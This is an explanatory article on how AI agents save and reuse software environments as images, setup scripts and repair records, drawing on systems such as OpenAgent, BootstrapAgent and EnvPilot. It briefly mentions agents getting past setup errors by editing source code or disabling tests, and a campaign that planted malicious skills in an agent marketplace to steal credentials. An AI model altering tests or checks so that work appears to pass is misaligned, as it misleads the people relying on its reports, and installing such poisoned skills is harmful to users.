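# How AI agents store and reuse the software environments they build, and what goes wrong when stored tools are out of date or trusted too much

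## What an agent builds and why it would keep it

An AI agent that takes on a specialised job, such as classifying medical images or testing a change to a large program, often needs software that is not yet on the machine. It can find and install that software without human help, but the work may take dozens of steps, and the result normally disappears when the job is over. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that save the working installation, the commands that produced it, or notes on the problems that came up, and start from there when a similar job arrives. This can save a lot of time and computation. But like any old software, a saved installation can go out of date, suit a different job from the one at hand, or contain code that nobody has looked at.

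### Agents, repositories and dependencies

A large language model on its own only produces text. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes tools as external pieces of software that the model can execute, and an agent as a system in which the model uses such tools to work through a task in several steps. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then chooses the next command based on everything so far.

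Much specialised software sits in code repositories, which are project folders that developers publish on sites such as GitHub. A repository normally holds the source code, a README file with instructions for people, and one or more lists of the other software the code needs, called its dependencies. Most dependencies are packages, bundles of code that an installer such as Python's pip downloads. Packages have dependencies of their own, so a short list can lead to many downloads. Some dependencies are not in the package lists. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, Auralis, where the Python audio package sounddevice installed without errors but failed on import because the operating system lacked PortAudio, a library sounddevice needs. A program's execution environment is the operating system, packages, files and settings it needs to run.

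A new release of a package can also break code that worked with the old one. Developers guard against this by pinning versions. The line "SomePackage == 1.2.3" in a requirements file makes pip install exactly that release. PyPA's *Repeatable Installs*, a page of pip's documentation, describes how to pin the dependencies of dependencies as well and add hashes, short fingerprints of each package's contents, so that pip rejects a download whose contents have changed. A lockfile gathers these details in one file so that another machine can install the same packages. Python had several competing lockfile formats until Cannon (2024) proposed a common one in *PEP 751*, which the Python community accepted in March 2025. Neither pins nor a Python lockfile would have supplied the missing PortAudio, however, because pip was not responsible for installing it.

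To save a whole environment, an agent needs an image, which is a frozen copy of it. Docker, which makes the container software that most setup agents use, defines a container as a runnable instance of an image. An agent can start any number of identical containers from one image, each largely isolated from the rest of the machine. According to Docker's *What is an image?*, an image packages all the files, libraries and configuration that the container needs. Nobody can modify an image after it is created; people can only make a new one or add layers of file changes on top.

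Removing a container deletes every change made inside it, except those saved to persistent storage. But Docker can save a container's current state as a new image, so an agent that has spent twenty minutes installing software can keep the result with one command. The agent can also create an image by writing a Dockerfile, a type of setup script that lists the build steps Docker runs from a clean start.

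### One setup, step by step

An agent that begins with nothing prepared makes a cold start. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next. The agent clones the repository (copies it to its machine), reads the README and the package lists, infers the setup commands, runs them, sees something fail, fixes it and tries again.

Li and colleagues trace such an attempt on DataHub, a project that combines Java services, Python tools and a web front end. The agent spent its first three steps on system and language packages. At step 7 it installed version 17 of Node, the program that runs the front end's JavaScript. The installation succeeded, and the mistake showed only at step 14, when the agent tried to validate the front end. Node 17 ships with a version of the OpenSSL encryption library that has dropped an old hashing method that the front end's build tool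 still needed. An agent that repairs one command at a time starts looking near step 14, where the error appeared, while the wrong version of Node is still installed. In this example, the agent was cleaning up and retrying from step 17 to step 28.

Other faults occur because a package and the module it supplies can have different names. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, describe a repository whose code imports "docx". The package that supplies this module is "python-docx", but a different package is named "docx". Repo2Run, an earlier setup agent, overlooked the evidence in the repository's own package list and installed the wrong package. Pan and colleagues add that many requirements stay hidden until something runs. Installing a package may reveal that a compiler is missing, the compiler may need a system library, and once the tests load they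 may need a database that nobody has started.

Fu and colleagues measured the time and tokens that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used on cold starts in three collections of repositories. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for. The median run took between 285 and 392 seconds and used between about 594,000 and 798,000 tokens, depending on the collection. Pan and colleagues recorded a mean of 1.85 million tokens and 36.5 steps for Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model, but their sample leaned towards difficult repositories because they had favoured ones that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps.

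Most of those tokens are old text. The model re-reads the conversation so far before each new command, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that this re-reading accounts for most of the tokens and most of the cost, even though an output token costs roughly eighty times as much as a re-read one. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. Thirty steps then produce 30,000 tokens of new text and 435,000 tokens of re-reading, and a ten-step detour raises the re-reading total to 780,000.

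The expense is therefore concentrated in repairs. In the runs that Li and colleagues analysed, a planned step cost $0.002 to $0.003, while a repair cost $0.057 to $0.20 and took up to 4.9 minutes. Between 65% and 94% of repairs occurred in two stages, installing the project's packages and preparing its test tools. In *DeployBench* (2026), a test of agents on research software, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about twice as many tokens in failed runs as in successful ones, averaging 2.94 million and 1.49 million respectively.

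With GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues' system needed an average of 18 to 45 cents and 14 to 21 minutes to set up a repository, and few people would build a library to save that once. The case for keeping the result is stronger when many agents, or one agent on many days, would otherwise repeat the same discoveries. It also depends on how much of the job is setup. In the coding tasks that *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined, the setup phase, which included planning and a first reproduction of the problem, took only about 10% of the rounds.

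When the session ends, the agent loses the container and the software installed in it. It also loses the conversation, including the knowledge that DataHub's front end cannot use Node 17. Fu and colleagues describe such knowledge as "trapped" in one conversation, where the next agent to open the same repository cannot reach it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about agents in general in *SoK*, a survey of reusable agent skills. They note that an agent that has fixed a certain kind of bug a hundred times approaches the next one as if it were new.

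### What an agent can keep

An agent with an experience library, a lasting store of material from earlier tasks, can make a warm start instead. Such a library holds three main kinds of items.

The most direct thing for an agent to keep is a runnable environment, usually an image. For DataHub, this would be a saved system with a suitable version of Node already installed, and a later agent would only have to start a container from it. OpenAgent, introduced in *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (Lyu, Cong et al., 2023), saves its environments this way. The drawback is that images are large. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up AI research code, counts the size of the finished environment among the resources an agent uses, alongside time and tokens.

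An agent can also keep instructions for rebuilding the environment. ToolMaker, a system by Wölflein and colleagues, records every action that changes the environment while its agent installs a repository, then combines them into a setup script or Dockerfile. It also keeps a snapshot of the installed system. A script is small and human-readable, but running it means downloading and installing everything again, and the downloads may have changed.

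Repair records are the lightest of the three. Each pairs a setup problem with the fix that worked, such as the import "docx" with the package "python-docx". The setup agent in *SetupX* (2026) can look up these records and try a stored fix in a sandbox. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes the entries as containing information about errors, repair suggestions and executable commands. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the histories of past setup runs into structured guidance for new ones. A repair record can help with a repository that no agent has seen before, which an image of another project seldom can. The agent still has to do the installation, because the record runs nothing on its own.

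Some systems combine these forms. Fu and colleagues save a directory that contains a setup script and, in a separate file, a playbook of known failures. An agent can use the playbook when the setup doesn't go to plan.

### Why this differs from caching answers

Caching a tool's answers solves a different problem from storing the tool itself. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often make the same call to the same tool. In one set of film-recommendation tasks, more than 40% of the calls were repeats. The system stores a reply and returns it when the call is repeated, so the tool doesn't have to run again. If two people ask for the weather in London within a minute of each other, the second can get the first one's answer.

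Such a cache has to distinguish lookups from commands. Zhai and colleagues store the results of lookups but never of commands such as sending a message, because answering a repeated command from the cache would leave the second message unsent. Each stored result expires, by default after 60 seconds for live data and an hour for settled facts.

A stored environment contains a program that is ready to run. The agent doesn't have to install the program again, but it still has to run it on each new input. Stored environments also have no obvious expiry time. A weather report goes out of date at a fairly predictable rate, whereas a setup script may work for two years and then suddenly fail because someone withdrew a package it needs.

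### From small functions to whole repositories

The idea of storing procedures is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human thinking that formalized "procedural memory", or knowing how to do things, decades ago. An early example among language-model agents is Voyager (2023), which plays the building game Minecraft. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, Voyager proposes increasingly complex tasks for itself, and when it succeeds at a new one, the solution becomes a candidate for a library of skills stored as code. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, from the same year, had models write their own tools.

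The tools in this early work were small. Lyu and colleagues describe them as single-file scripts. Wölflein and colleagues say they were limited because the models wrote each tool from scratch and the systems could not run shell commands or read and write files, which rules out installing anything substantial. Their own system, ToolMaker, turns a scientific paper's published code into an image of the software environment and a Python function that another agent can call. It correctly implemented 80% of 15 test tasks, most of them medical. OpenAgent had already applied the same idea to repositories in fields from finance to chemistry.

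A short function that a model wrote for itself may need little more than the Python interpreter. The move to configured repositories added a risk, because they depend on packages, system libraries and sometimes trained models from many different people, any of whom may change or abandon their part.

### How reuse goes wrong

A stored item is stale when it no longer works, or works less well than it once did. The usual cause is drift, a change in the outside world that breaks something the item depends on. Lyu and colleagues found this problem in a photo-restoration repository whose official Dockerfile had stopped working because of a lack of maintenance. A contributor had proposed a correct version in a pull request, but OpenAgent sometimes tried to patch the old file instead and failed. People wrote that Dockerfile, but one that an agent writes and stores can go stale in the same way.

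An item that works correctly can still be wrong for the task. In a finance task, OpenAgent searched GitHub and picked vnpy, a repository suited to automated trading, when the user wanted to explore particular research models. It had relied on README files, which can be vague about what the software does or overstate it. An agent that searches its own library by short descriptions can make the same mistake and choose a false match, an item that looks suitable but is not.

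The remaining danger is code that nobody has reviewed. An agent that installs a repository runs strangers' programs, and once it has saved the result, later tasks run them again, perhaps with less scrutiny. Jiang and colleagues report a campaign, ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace for agents and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Those skills were published for others to install, so a private library may never face an attack of that kind. But its owner can judge the risk only with a record of where each item came from, who or what made it, and what sources it was built from.

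## The store-and-reload loop in OpenAgent

OpenAgent was among the first agents to save whole configured repositories and load them again for later tasks. *GITAGENT* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system under that earlier name and tested it on 30 requests covering four repositories. Lyu and colleagues then renamed it, built a much larger test called OpenAct, and presented the system and the test in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They also published the system's prompts, the standing instructions that each of its agents receives, so readers can see where one agent relies on another's work without checking it.

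### The four phases

OpenAgent works in four phases: search, setup, apply and store. A main agent receives the user's request and passes parts of the work to specialised agents. Each has its own prompt and reports back when it finishes. The agent that applies a repository receives the README and the location of any data, but not the installation log.

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
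solve(query, library):

    # Search
    item = pick from library by name and description
    if item found:
        container = start item.image            # skips setup
        notes     = item.notes
    else:
        if query names a repository:
            candidates = search GitHub by name
        else:
            candidates = search GitHub by topics guessed from query
        repo = a candidate whose README seems to fit query

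        # Setup
        container = install repo in Docker, repairing errors
        notes     = none

    # Apply
    result = use the repository in container, guided by notes
    if result falls short:
        apply again, or search for another repository

    # Store
    library.save(image       = snapshot of container,
                 description = functions listed in README,
                 notes       = old notes, rewritten after this run)
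    return result
```

The real order is looser, because the model decides at each point what to do next.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the loop with Qlib, Microsoft's platform for investment research. A user wanted to train LightGBM, a forecasting model, on Chinese share prices from 2008 to 2018, test it on the following period, and receive a list of the simulated trades. When its library has nothing suitable, OpenAgent turns a query like this into GitHub topics, such as "fintech" and "machine-learning", then reads the READMEs of the repositories it finds.

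Once Qlib was installed, the apply agent opened a configuration file, changed four dates and ran the training. The output did not include the trades. The agent searched the repository's issues and found a post from a user who had obtained the trades by adding a block to the configuration file. It added the block, reran the training and wrote a short script to extract the trades from the long output.

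Setup can involve the same trial and error. For AiZynthFinder, which plans how to make a molecule from available chemicals, the agent looked for a Dockerfile, found none, and installed Python 3.9 and the package itself. Its first download of the required data failed because the destination folder did not exist, so it created the folder and tried again. A later agent that loads the saved image does not have to repeat these steps.

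After a task, OpenAgent saves a Docker image of the environment, a description of what the repository can do, and notes on how to use the repository efficiently. The agent writes the description from the README. It writes the notes from the history of the latest run, improving any notes that already exist. In the Qlib example, a useful note would give the configuration block for listing trades, so that the next agent could add it before the first run.

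OpenAgent does not run a separate test before saving a repository. It stores the repository once it considers the query answered, and in the 2023 trials the success rates for applying and storing were identical for all four repositories. Lyu and colleagues also did not include a cleaning step in the store phase, so an image of Qlib could still contain the first user's dates or uploaded files. The apply prompt includes an instruction to check that the configuration suits the query, which offers some protection against the old dates.

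### Finding a repository without a library

OpenAct tests the whole process from search to answer. Lyu and colleagues consulted specialists in seven fields, including finance, chemistry and bioinformatics, and chose 21 repositories that could solve typical problems. They kept only repositories that had been actively maintained in the previous six months, which probably made broken installations rarer than on GitHub at large. GPT-4 drafted the tasks, and people tested and filtered them down to 113. Each task is worded three ways, for a total of 339 queries.

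The wordings differ in how much they reveal about the repository. When the query gave the repository's name and address, OpenAgent found the right one 96% of the time. This fell to 66% when the query gave only a hint about the field or some keywords, and to 32% when it gave no hint. The team attributes the low figure to the agent struggling to guess GitHub topics from the query alone. GitHub did not offer a search by meaning, so an agent that guessed the topic poorly could miss the right repository.

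With no stored experience, OpenAgent running on GPT-4 had an average pass rate of 47.3% across the seven fields. A single agent with the same GitHub actions averaged 24.6%, and GPT-4 without tools averaged 19.5%. OpenAgent's rate fell to 40.3% when it had no access to issues and pull requests.

But using a repository did not always help. In chemistry, GPT-4 without tools passed 68.2% of the queries, while OpenAgent passed only 34.9%. Lyu and colleagues attribute such results to making a model use tools when it could already answer correctly, since each interaction with a tool can introduce a mistake. A stored repository could cause the same problem if an agent uses it unnecessarily just because it is in the library.

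### The reuse experiment

Lyu and colleagues tested the library on the 51 OpenAct queries for Qlib and AiZynthFinder. They rate both repositories as hard to apply, meaning that a user has to modify source code or consult issues and pull requests. They ran the queries once, had the GPT-4 version of OpenAgent store the repositories with its notes, and ran the same queries again with the stored material. GPT-3.5 also used the notes GPT-4 had written.

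| Model | Passed without stored experience | Passed with stored experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 51 (17.6%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| GPT-4 | 24 of 51 (47.0%) | 42 of 51 (82.3%) |

The published percentages work out to 21 more passes for GPT-3.5 and 18 more for GPT-4. With the library, GPT-3.5 also did better than GPT-4 had done without it, so a capable agent's work can evidently help a cheaper agent later.

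These gains are large, but they were measured on the same queries that GPT-4 had already worked through before it finished its notes. The prompt for writing notes focuses on the process and tells the agent that it need not mention results, but the notes could still contain the exact setting that one of the 51 queries required. An agent with a real library would more often meet a query that resembled an old one without matching it, and the experiment did not measure the gain in that case. The team could have measured it by building the library from some of the tasks and testing it on the others.

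The experiment also covered only 17 separate tasks on two repositories, rather than 51, because every OpenAct task has three wordings. All four counts in the table happen to be divisible by three, so the percentages would be the same if the team had counted 3, 10, 8 and 14 passes out of 17.

It is also unclear which part of the stored material helped. In the first run, OpenAgent had to find the repository on GitHub, install it and work out how to use it. In the second, it had a ready environment and GPT-4's notes. It also had only two stored repositories to choose from, one for finance and one for chemistry, so some of the gain may have come from an easier search. Lyu and colleagues did not test the environment and the notes separately.

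The 2023 trials suggest that the two would help with different repositories. Lyu and colleagues recorded about 199,000 tokens per query on average for Qlib, against about 80,000 for the photo-restoration repository Bringing-Old-Photos-Back-to-Life. They attribute Qlib's token use to writing configuration files, which an agent still has to do after loading an image. The photo repository needed the most work during setup, which an image would eliminate. But neither version of the paper gives tokens or running time for a query answered from the library, so the saving has not been measured.

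GPT-4 also graded each final answer by comparing it with an expert's. In a check of 120 results, its scores matched human scores 87.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the counts by a few but are unlikely to account for gains of 18 and 21.

Both models are long out of date, and the pass rates are of historical interest. The GPT-4 version was a preview from January 2024. A current model would probably pass many more of these tasks without a library, leaving less room for stored experience to improve the result.

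### Choosing a stored repository

When a query arrives, the search agent sees the name and description of each stored repository. Its prompt includes the words "your colleagues have explored some repositories" and a request to reuse one if the agent thinks it might solve the task. According to the main text of the 2023 paper, the agent also reviews earlier experience at this point, but the published prompt mentions only names and descriptions.

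A new repository from GitHub has to pass a stricter test. Under the prompts Lyu and colleagues published in 2023, the agent reads the README, explains its judgement and answers yes or no. It must answer no if the README lacks commands for running the program on the query. The agent can therefore accept a repository that has been in its library for a year on weaker evidence than one it has just found.

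This choice allows false matches, and the descriptions make them more likely. The agent writes each description from the README and is instructed to cover only what the repository does, so the description leaves out the software's version, the installation date and the tasks on which the repository failed.

The vnpy mistake came from the same kind of text. The README mentioned quantitative analysis but didn't explain whether users could configure a model such as the LSTM neural network. In a more successful example, the agent rejected a candidate that did not seem to support LightGBM and chose Qlib instead. If OpenAgent had mistaken its vnpy run for a success, it would have stored that repository too, and on the next finance query it would have read a description based on the same vague README.

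The main agent can search again when a result looks inadequate, so an obvious mismatch may cause only a delay. A plausible wrong answer is harder to catch. For example, OpenAgent sometimes gave Qlib the wrong date range even with the right repository, and a forecast for the wrong years can look much like the one requested.

In the 2023 retrieval test, the agent picked the correct stored repository every time. But it had only four to choose from, for investment, photo restoration, gene sequencing and chemistry, and Lyu and colleagues reused the queries that had led the agent to store them. The agent may still struggle to choose between similar repositories, such as vnpy and Qlib, which are both used for quantitative investment.

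### Loading it without a check

After a match, OpenAgent starts the saved image and goes straight to the apply phase. The apply prompt describes the environment and data as ready, and forbids the agent to run setup commands or check the relevant files. This makes sense a minute after installation, when a second check would waste tokens, but OpenAgent uses the same prompt for an image it saved months ago.

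The agent may install a package if it finds one missing, but it cannot look for problems before they cause a failure. Suppose someone stored Qlib in 2024 with share prices up to that year, and a user in 2026 asked for a test on the latest prices. Unless the user supplied a download link, the prompt would forbid the agent to update the data, and the program would run normally on the old prices.

Drift had broken the photo-restoration repository's official Dockerfile. Its base image, the ready-made system on which Docker builds the rest, was no longer available. In one run that Lyu and colleagues describe, the agent read the error, found a pull request that dealt with it and switched to a newer base image. That build worked, while the attempts in which the agent patched the old file on its own failed.

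A saved image would have avoided this fault because it contains its own copy of the base, but data and online services outside the image can still change. Lyu and colleagues cite frequent changes to GitHub repositories as an obstacle to reproducing their experiments. They describe no expiry rule that would make OpenAgent rebuild or discard an old image.

### Saving a stranger's code

The successful Dockerfile repair also added code that the repository's owners may not have accepted, since anyone can open a pull request on a public repository. Lyu and colleagues instruct the agent to judge whether a pull request is relevant and how it would solve the problem. They do not ask it to check who wrote the pull request, whether the owners approved it or whether the change is safe.

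The test for choosing a repository has the same gap, since it covers only what the software does and how to run it. Docker limits what harmful code can do to the rest of the machine, but the container can reach the internet and may hold the user's files, which the apply agent uploads there. Neither version of the paper describes a record of which pull requests went into an image, so a later agent would learn of a patch only if the notes mentioned it.

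## What is saved: images, setup scripts and repair records

OpenAgent's images let a later agent skip installation, but it is hard to tell what went into them. Setup scripts and repair records are easier to read. The three forms also differ in how exactly they preserve a working environment, what resources they take to keep, and whether they are useful for a different repository.

In an invented example, an agent is setting up a Python project that analyses tide measurements. The requirements file pins pandas, a package for working with tables, to version 2.0.3 but does not list NumPy, the numerical package that pandas relies on. The pandas developers built that release for NumPy 1 but set no upper limit on the NumPy version, so pip installs NumPy 2 without reporting a conflict. The program then fails at the line "import pandas" with the error "numpy.dtype size changed". The agent works out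 the cause and installs NumPy 1.26.4, and the project's tests pass.

### Images and what they capture by accident

A Docker image is a stack of layers. Each layer holds the files that differ from the layers below it, and a program in the container sees the whole stack as one ordinary file system. When Docker starts a container, it adds an empty, writable layer on top. If a program changes a file from the image, Docker first copies the file into the writable layer and then changes the copy, a technique called copy-on-write.

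The command "docker commit" turns the writable layer into a permanent one. For the tide project, the result is the original Python image plus a layer with pandas, NumPy 1.26.4 and anything else the agent changed. Because each commit stores only the differences, an agent can commit often. The agent in *SetupX* commits its container before trying a stored fix and returns to that snapshot if the fix fails. But the full stack of layers often takes up several gigabytes if it includes a deep-learning library, and a machine with none of the layers must download them all.

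A commit also saves files that the program does not need. Like OpenAgent's images, the tide image may contain the first user's data, along with pip's cached downloads and test output. It can also contain credentials. If the agent cloned a private repository using a web address containing an access token, Git keeps that address in a configuration file. Docker also copies the container's environment variables, which people often use to pass in access keys, into the new image.

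If an earlier layer of an image contains a secret, deleting the file later only hides it, and anyone who has the image can still extract it. An agent that commits after every stage therefore has to remove a secret before the next commit, not at the end of the job.

Edits to the project's source code are harder to spot. An agent might get past an error by changing a line of the program or disabling a test, and no one would notice the edit in the image without comparing the file with the published version. Chen and colleagues forbid their agent to modify tests. Fu and colleagues forbid theirs to modify the project's main source code. They do allow setup commands that alter the downloaded copy, but they log those commands as warnings.

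An image also leaves some things out. A commit saves files but not running programs, so a database that the agent started will not be running in the next container. The commit also omits variables that the agent set in its shell and any folders mounted from the host machine. BootstrapAgent, the system by Fu and colleagues, mounts the repository this way, so an image of its container would lack the project's own code.

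### Recording the installation as a script

ToolMaker builds its script from the actions that could have changed the environment. Wölflein and colleagues count running a command as such an action, but not opening a file. The agent begins in a standard Python 3.12 image, and ToolMaker writes each recorded action as a shell command. For the tide project, a recording of this type would look like this:

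```
git clone https://github.com/example/tides
cd tides
pip install -r requirements.txt     # pandas 2.0.3 and NumPy 2
pip install "numpy==1.26.4"         # replaces NumPy 2
```

The recording omits the agent's reading of the README and the error message but includes its mistake, so every rebuild will download NumPy 2 and then replace it. Wölflein and colleagues join the commands and do not describe a step that removes mistaken ones. The comments above are for the reader and are not in the script, so someone tidying it up might delete the unexplained last line as redundant.

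The alternative is to ask an agent to write an installation script itself. Wölflein and colleagues did this with OpenHands, a general coding agent, and its script crashed on 7 of their 15 tasks, while ToolMaker's installation stage failed on none. This favours recording, but ToolMaker also took more actions per tool, an average of 21.8 compared with 7.5 for OpenHands, so some of the crashes may be due to OpenHands stopping too early.

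ToolMaker restores its snapshot before each new attempt at writing the Python function for the user's task, so files left by a failed version cannot affect the next one. The whole process cost an average of $0.94 per tool.

### Adding checks and reasons

BootstrapAgent saves more than the commands. Fu and colleagues call its output a contract and define it as C = (I, D, M, S, H). The table shows each part for the tide project.

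| Part | Contents | Tide project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Setup commands, in order | Install Python 3.11, then `pip install pandas==2.0.3 numpy==1.26.4` |
| D | Read-only checks of the finished environment | `python -c "import pandas"` |
| M | The cheapest test that gives real evidence that the project works | `pytest tests/test_load.py` |
| S | The strongest test that can run locally, if there is one | `pytest` |
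| H | Condensed notes on failures and repairs | "pandas 2.0.3 fails with NumPy 2" |

The contract assumes a nearly bare Ubuntu system, so I has to install Python. BootstrapAgent accepts the contract only if M passes, but S need not pass. BootstrapAgent often takes S from the project's own automated tests, which may need passwords, special hardware or hours to run.

On disk, the contract is a directory named ".bootstrap". It contains separate scripts for setup, diagnosis and testing, a file that links commands to the evidence for them in the repository, and a list of commands that look risky. BootstrapAgent still runs those commands, but a reviewer can use the list to decide what to check first. A developer who wonders why the setup script keeps NumPy at an older version can find the reason in H.

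BootstrapAgent took a median of 24.6 minutes and 43,800 tokens to produce and test a contract across 212 repositories. The slowest tenth of cases took at least 79 minutes, and the tenth that used the most tokens used at least 169,200. These token counts are low for this kind of work, probably because for each repair BootstrapAgent sends the model a compact copy of the current plan and the latest test result instead of the whole conversation.

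Fu and colleagues warn that a contract can preserve a temporary workaround and that someone has to maintain the contract as the project changes. For example, the NumPy pin is correct for pandas 2.0.3, but if the project moves to a pandas release that supports NumPy 2, the pin will needlessly keep it on an older NumPy version.

### Dividing the script into blocks

HerAgent, the system by Li and colleagues, divides the script by purpose. One block might install system packages, another the project's dependencies and another the test tools. Each block has six fields:

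- a hash, which serves as its identifier
- a name
- a purpose
- a prelude, which restores settings such as the working directory
- the shell commands
- a validation command, such as one that checks whether the test program can find the tests

The prelude supplies some of what an image loses, since a new container does not inherit the old shell's settings.

When a block and its validation succeed, HerAgent commits the container and stores the image with the block and its logs. If a later failure points to an earlier block, HerAgent returns to the image saved just before that block. In the DataHub case, it could undo the installation of Node 17 and keep the system packages from the previous block.

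The script has to be divided by the purpose of its commands. When Li and colleagues cut it into eight fixed chunks instead, success on 54 repositories fell from 90.7% to 48.1%. Named blocks should also help people read the script, because the dependency block alone averaged 18 to 42 commands, depending on the benchmark.

### Choosing between an image and a script

An agent can repair a container without updating its setup script. Li and colleagues tested the effect by having HerAgent fix the live container without copying the fixes back into the script. Of the 54 repositories, 36 worked in the live container, but only 20 could be rebuilt from the script, and 14 passed the benchmark's own test. The full system, which does copy fixes back, got 52 working, rebuilt all 52 and passed the test on 49.

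The missing fixes explain only part of the gap, since fewer repositories worked in the live container to begin with. But 16 working containers could not be reproduced from their scripts. An image would have preserved those environments, including any unrecorded changes that made them work. The full system, which avoided this problem by copying fixes back, cost 31 cents and took 21 minutes per repository, compared with 7 cents and 6 minutes without that step.

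Researchers disagree about which result should count as reproducible. *SetupX* accepts an image, whether the agent built it from a Dockerfile or committed a container it had configured by hand. Li and colleagues require a script that passes a clean replay, meaning it works again in a fresh container. A committed image starts in the same state every time, but if its operating system needs a security update, the owner has to patch the image without knowing how the agent made it. With a script, the owner can change one line and rebuild, as long as the downloads still exist. A script may also work on a different type of processor, while an image normally contains programs compiled for one type.

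Keeping both the image and the setup script makes sense when storage is affordable. The image gives later agents a fast start, and the script lets people inspect the environment and rebuild it. But if a later agent fixes the image but not the script, the next rebuild from the script will bring the fault back.

### Repair records

EnvPilot, the system by Chen and colleagues, stores each repair record in three fields: problem, solution and action. The tide project would produce something like this:

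```
problem:   "import pandas" fails with "numpy.dtype size changed".
solution:  This pandas release needs NumPy 1, but pip installed
           NumPy 2. Install a NumPy version below 2.
action:    pip install "numpy<2"
```

Chen and colleagues give a real entry in which Cargo, the build tool for the Rust programming language, failed because the shared library libgcc_s.so.1 was missing. According to the solution field, Rust needs this library at run time, and the libgcc package supplies it. The action is "apk add libgcc".

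That command works on Alpine Linux, which uses the installer apk, but the entry does not mention Alpine. Chen and colleagues ran their tests on Ubuntu, which uses a different installer, so the command would fail there unless the agent used the solution field to translate it.

EnvPilot's initial library contains 667 entries drawn from the histories of 781 setup runs, both successful and failed. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 read the histories and extract the reusable parts, giving it three to five examples annotated by experts. They told the model to record only fixes that had worked and to describe problems without referring to a particular repository.

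They checked a random 5% of the entries by hand, about 34, and judged them accurate. With a sample this small, an error rate of up to about 8% in the full library would be plausible even if all 34 were correct. The library takes up little space. The libgcc entry has fewer than 300 characters, and 667 entries of that length would fit in 200 kilobytes.

SetupX's records, called experience units, have more fields. Each unit contains an identifier, signals for recognising the problem, advice in plain language, executable steps and usage counts. The signals can include error messages and conditions such as the operating system, which would have helped with the libgcc entry.

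One published unit deals with version conflicts in projects that use Poetry, a Python installer with its own lockfile. Its signals include the error "version solving failed". The advice is to resolve the conflict inside Poetry rather than bypass it with pip. The executable steps open the project's two package files and rerun Poetry's install command. They don't change any versions, so the agent still has to work out the fix. SetupX allows for this by having the agent write its own commands from the advice and use the stored steps only if it produces none.

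The Poetry unit had 63 recorded uses, of which 37 succeeded, 15 failed and 11 had an unclear effect. Unlike EnvPilot's three fields, these counts give a later agent some idea of whether the advice works.

### Distilling and merging records

SetupX distils its records in four steps. A model first reads an independent verdict on the finished environment, instead of relying on the setup agent's own claim of success. It then traces each problem forward to the action that solved it, which may have come many steps later. Next, it writes a unit for each root cause, keeping the general pattern as well as the commands. The last step is to look for duplicates.

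To find them, SetupX represents each unit as a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects the meaning of its text. It compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If a new unit scores at least 0.85 against an old one, a model checks whether the two mean the same thing. If they do, SetupX combines their signals and merges their advice. Otherwise, it stores the new unit separately.

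The second check is necessary because similar errors can have different causes. *SetupX* gives the example of Python's "ModuleNotFoundError", which may result from a missing Python package or a missing system library. Merging those two cases would produce confusing advice. But the NumPy error can occur with other packages built for NumPy 1, so merging those records would let one fix cover several packages.

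The threshold can also miss duplicates. If two descriptions of the same fault score 0.80, they never reach the model, so both stay in the library. It is also unclear whether a combined unit inherits the usage counts of the units merged into it. If it does, its success rate will partly measure advice that the merge has rewritten.

### How far each form transfers

Repair records transfer to other repositories more easily than images or full setup scripts. The NumPy record could help with any project that has the same error, although a project that needs NumPy 2 should upgrade pandas instead.

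Tests on new repositories support this kind of transfer. Chen and colleagues tested EnvPilot on 112 tasks in nine languages and excluded every repository that had contributed to its library. Over three runs, the average success rate was 74.1% with the library and 62.2% without it. In *SetupX*, the researchers removed all experience units that came from the 100 Python repositories used in the test, and the remaining units still raised the number of successful setups from 82 to 92.

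The evidence that EnvPilot needs all three fields is weaker. Removing either the solution or the action lowered its success rate from 75.0% to 67.0%, but the full system's rate varied between 69.6% and 77.7% across runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance. The library also appeared to hurt performance on C and C++ projects, where successes fell from 17 to 15 out of 25. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixes are easier to misapply when projects use varied build tools, but a difference of two tasks is too small to establish that.

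General wording helps a record apply to other repositories, but it omits the name of the repository where the agent learned the lesson. Neither the libgcc entry nor the Poetry unit has a field for its source, so a reader who doubts the advice has no link to the run that produced it.

| | Image | Setup script | Repair record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it preserves | The container's files, including undocumented fixes | The installation commands, sometimes with tests and reasons | One problem, its cause and a fix |
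| What it omits | Running programs, mounted folders and the reasons for changes | Any fix the agent did not write down | The rest of the environment, and often the source of the advice |
| Cost to keep and use | Up to many gigabytes, but a fast start | Little storage, but a new installation each time | Very little storage, but the agent must still do the setup |
| Who can inspect it | Someone with tools for comparing files and layers | Anyone who can read shell commands | Almost anyone, though the origin may be missing |
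| Where it transfers | Tasks that need the same software | The same repository, including on other machines | Other repositories with the same problem |

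## Checking that an environment works before saving it

An agent usually decides for itself when an installation is finished, often using a check that shows little about whether the program works. If the check misses a fault, the agent saves a broken environment as a working one, and every later agent that loads it starts with the same fault, even if nothing has gone out of date.

### What each check can show

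In the tide example, pip installed pandas 2.0.3 and NumPy 2 without reporting an error. Its exit code (the number a command returns when it ends) was 0, which means only that pip detected no failure. An agent that trusted the exit code would have saved an environment in which pandas could not load.

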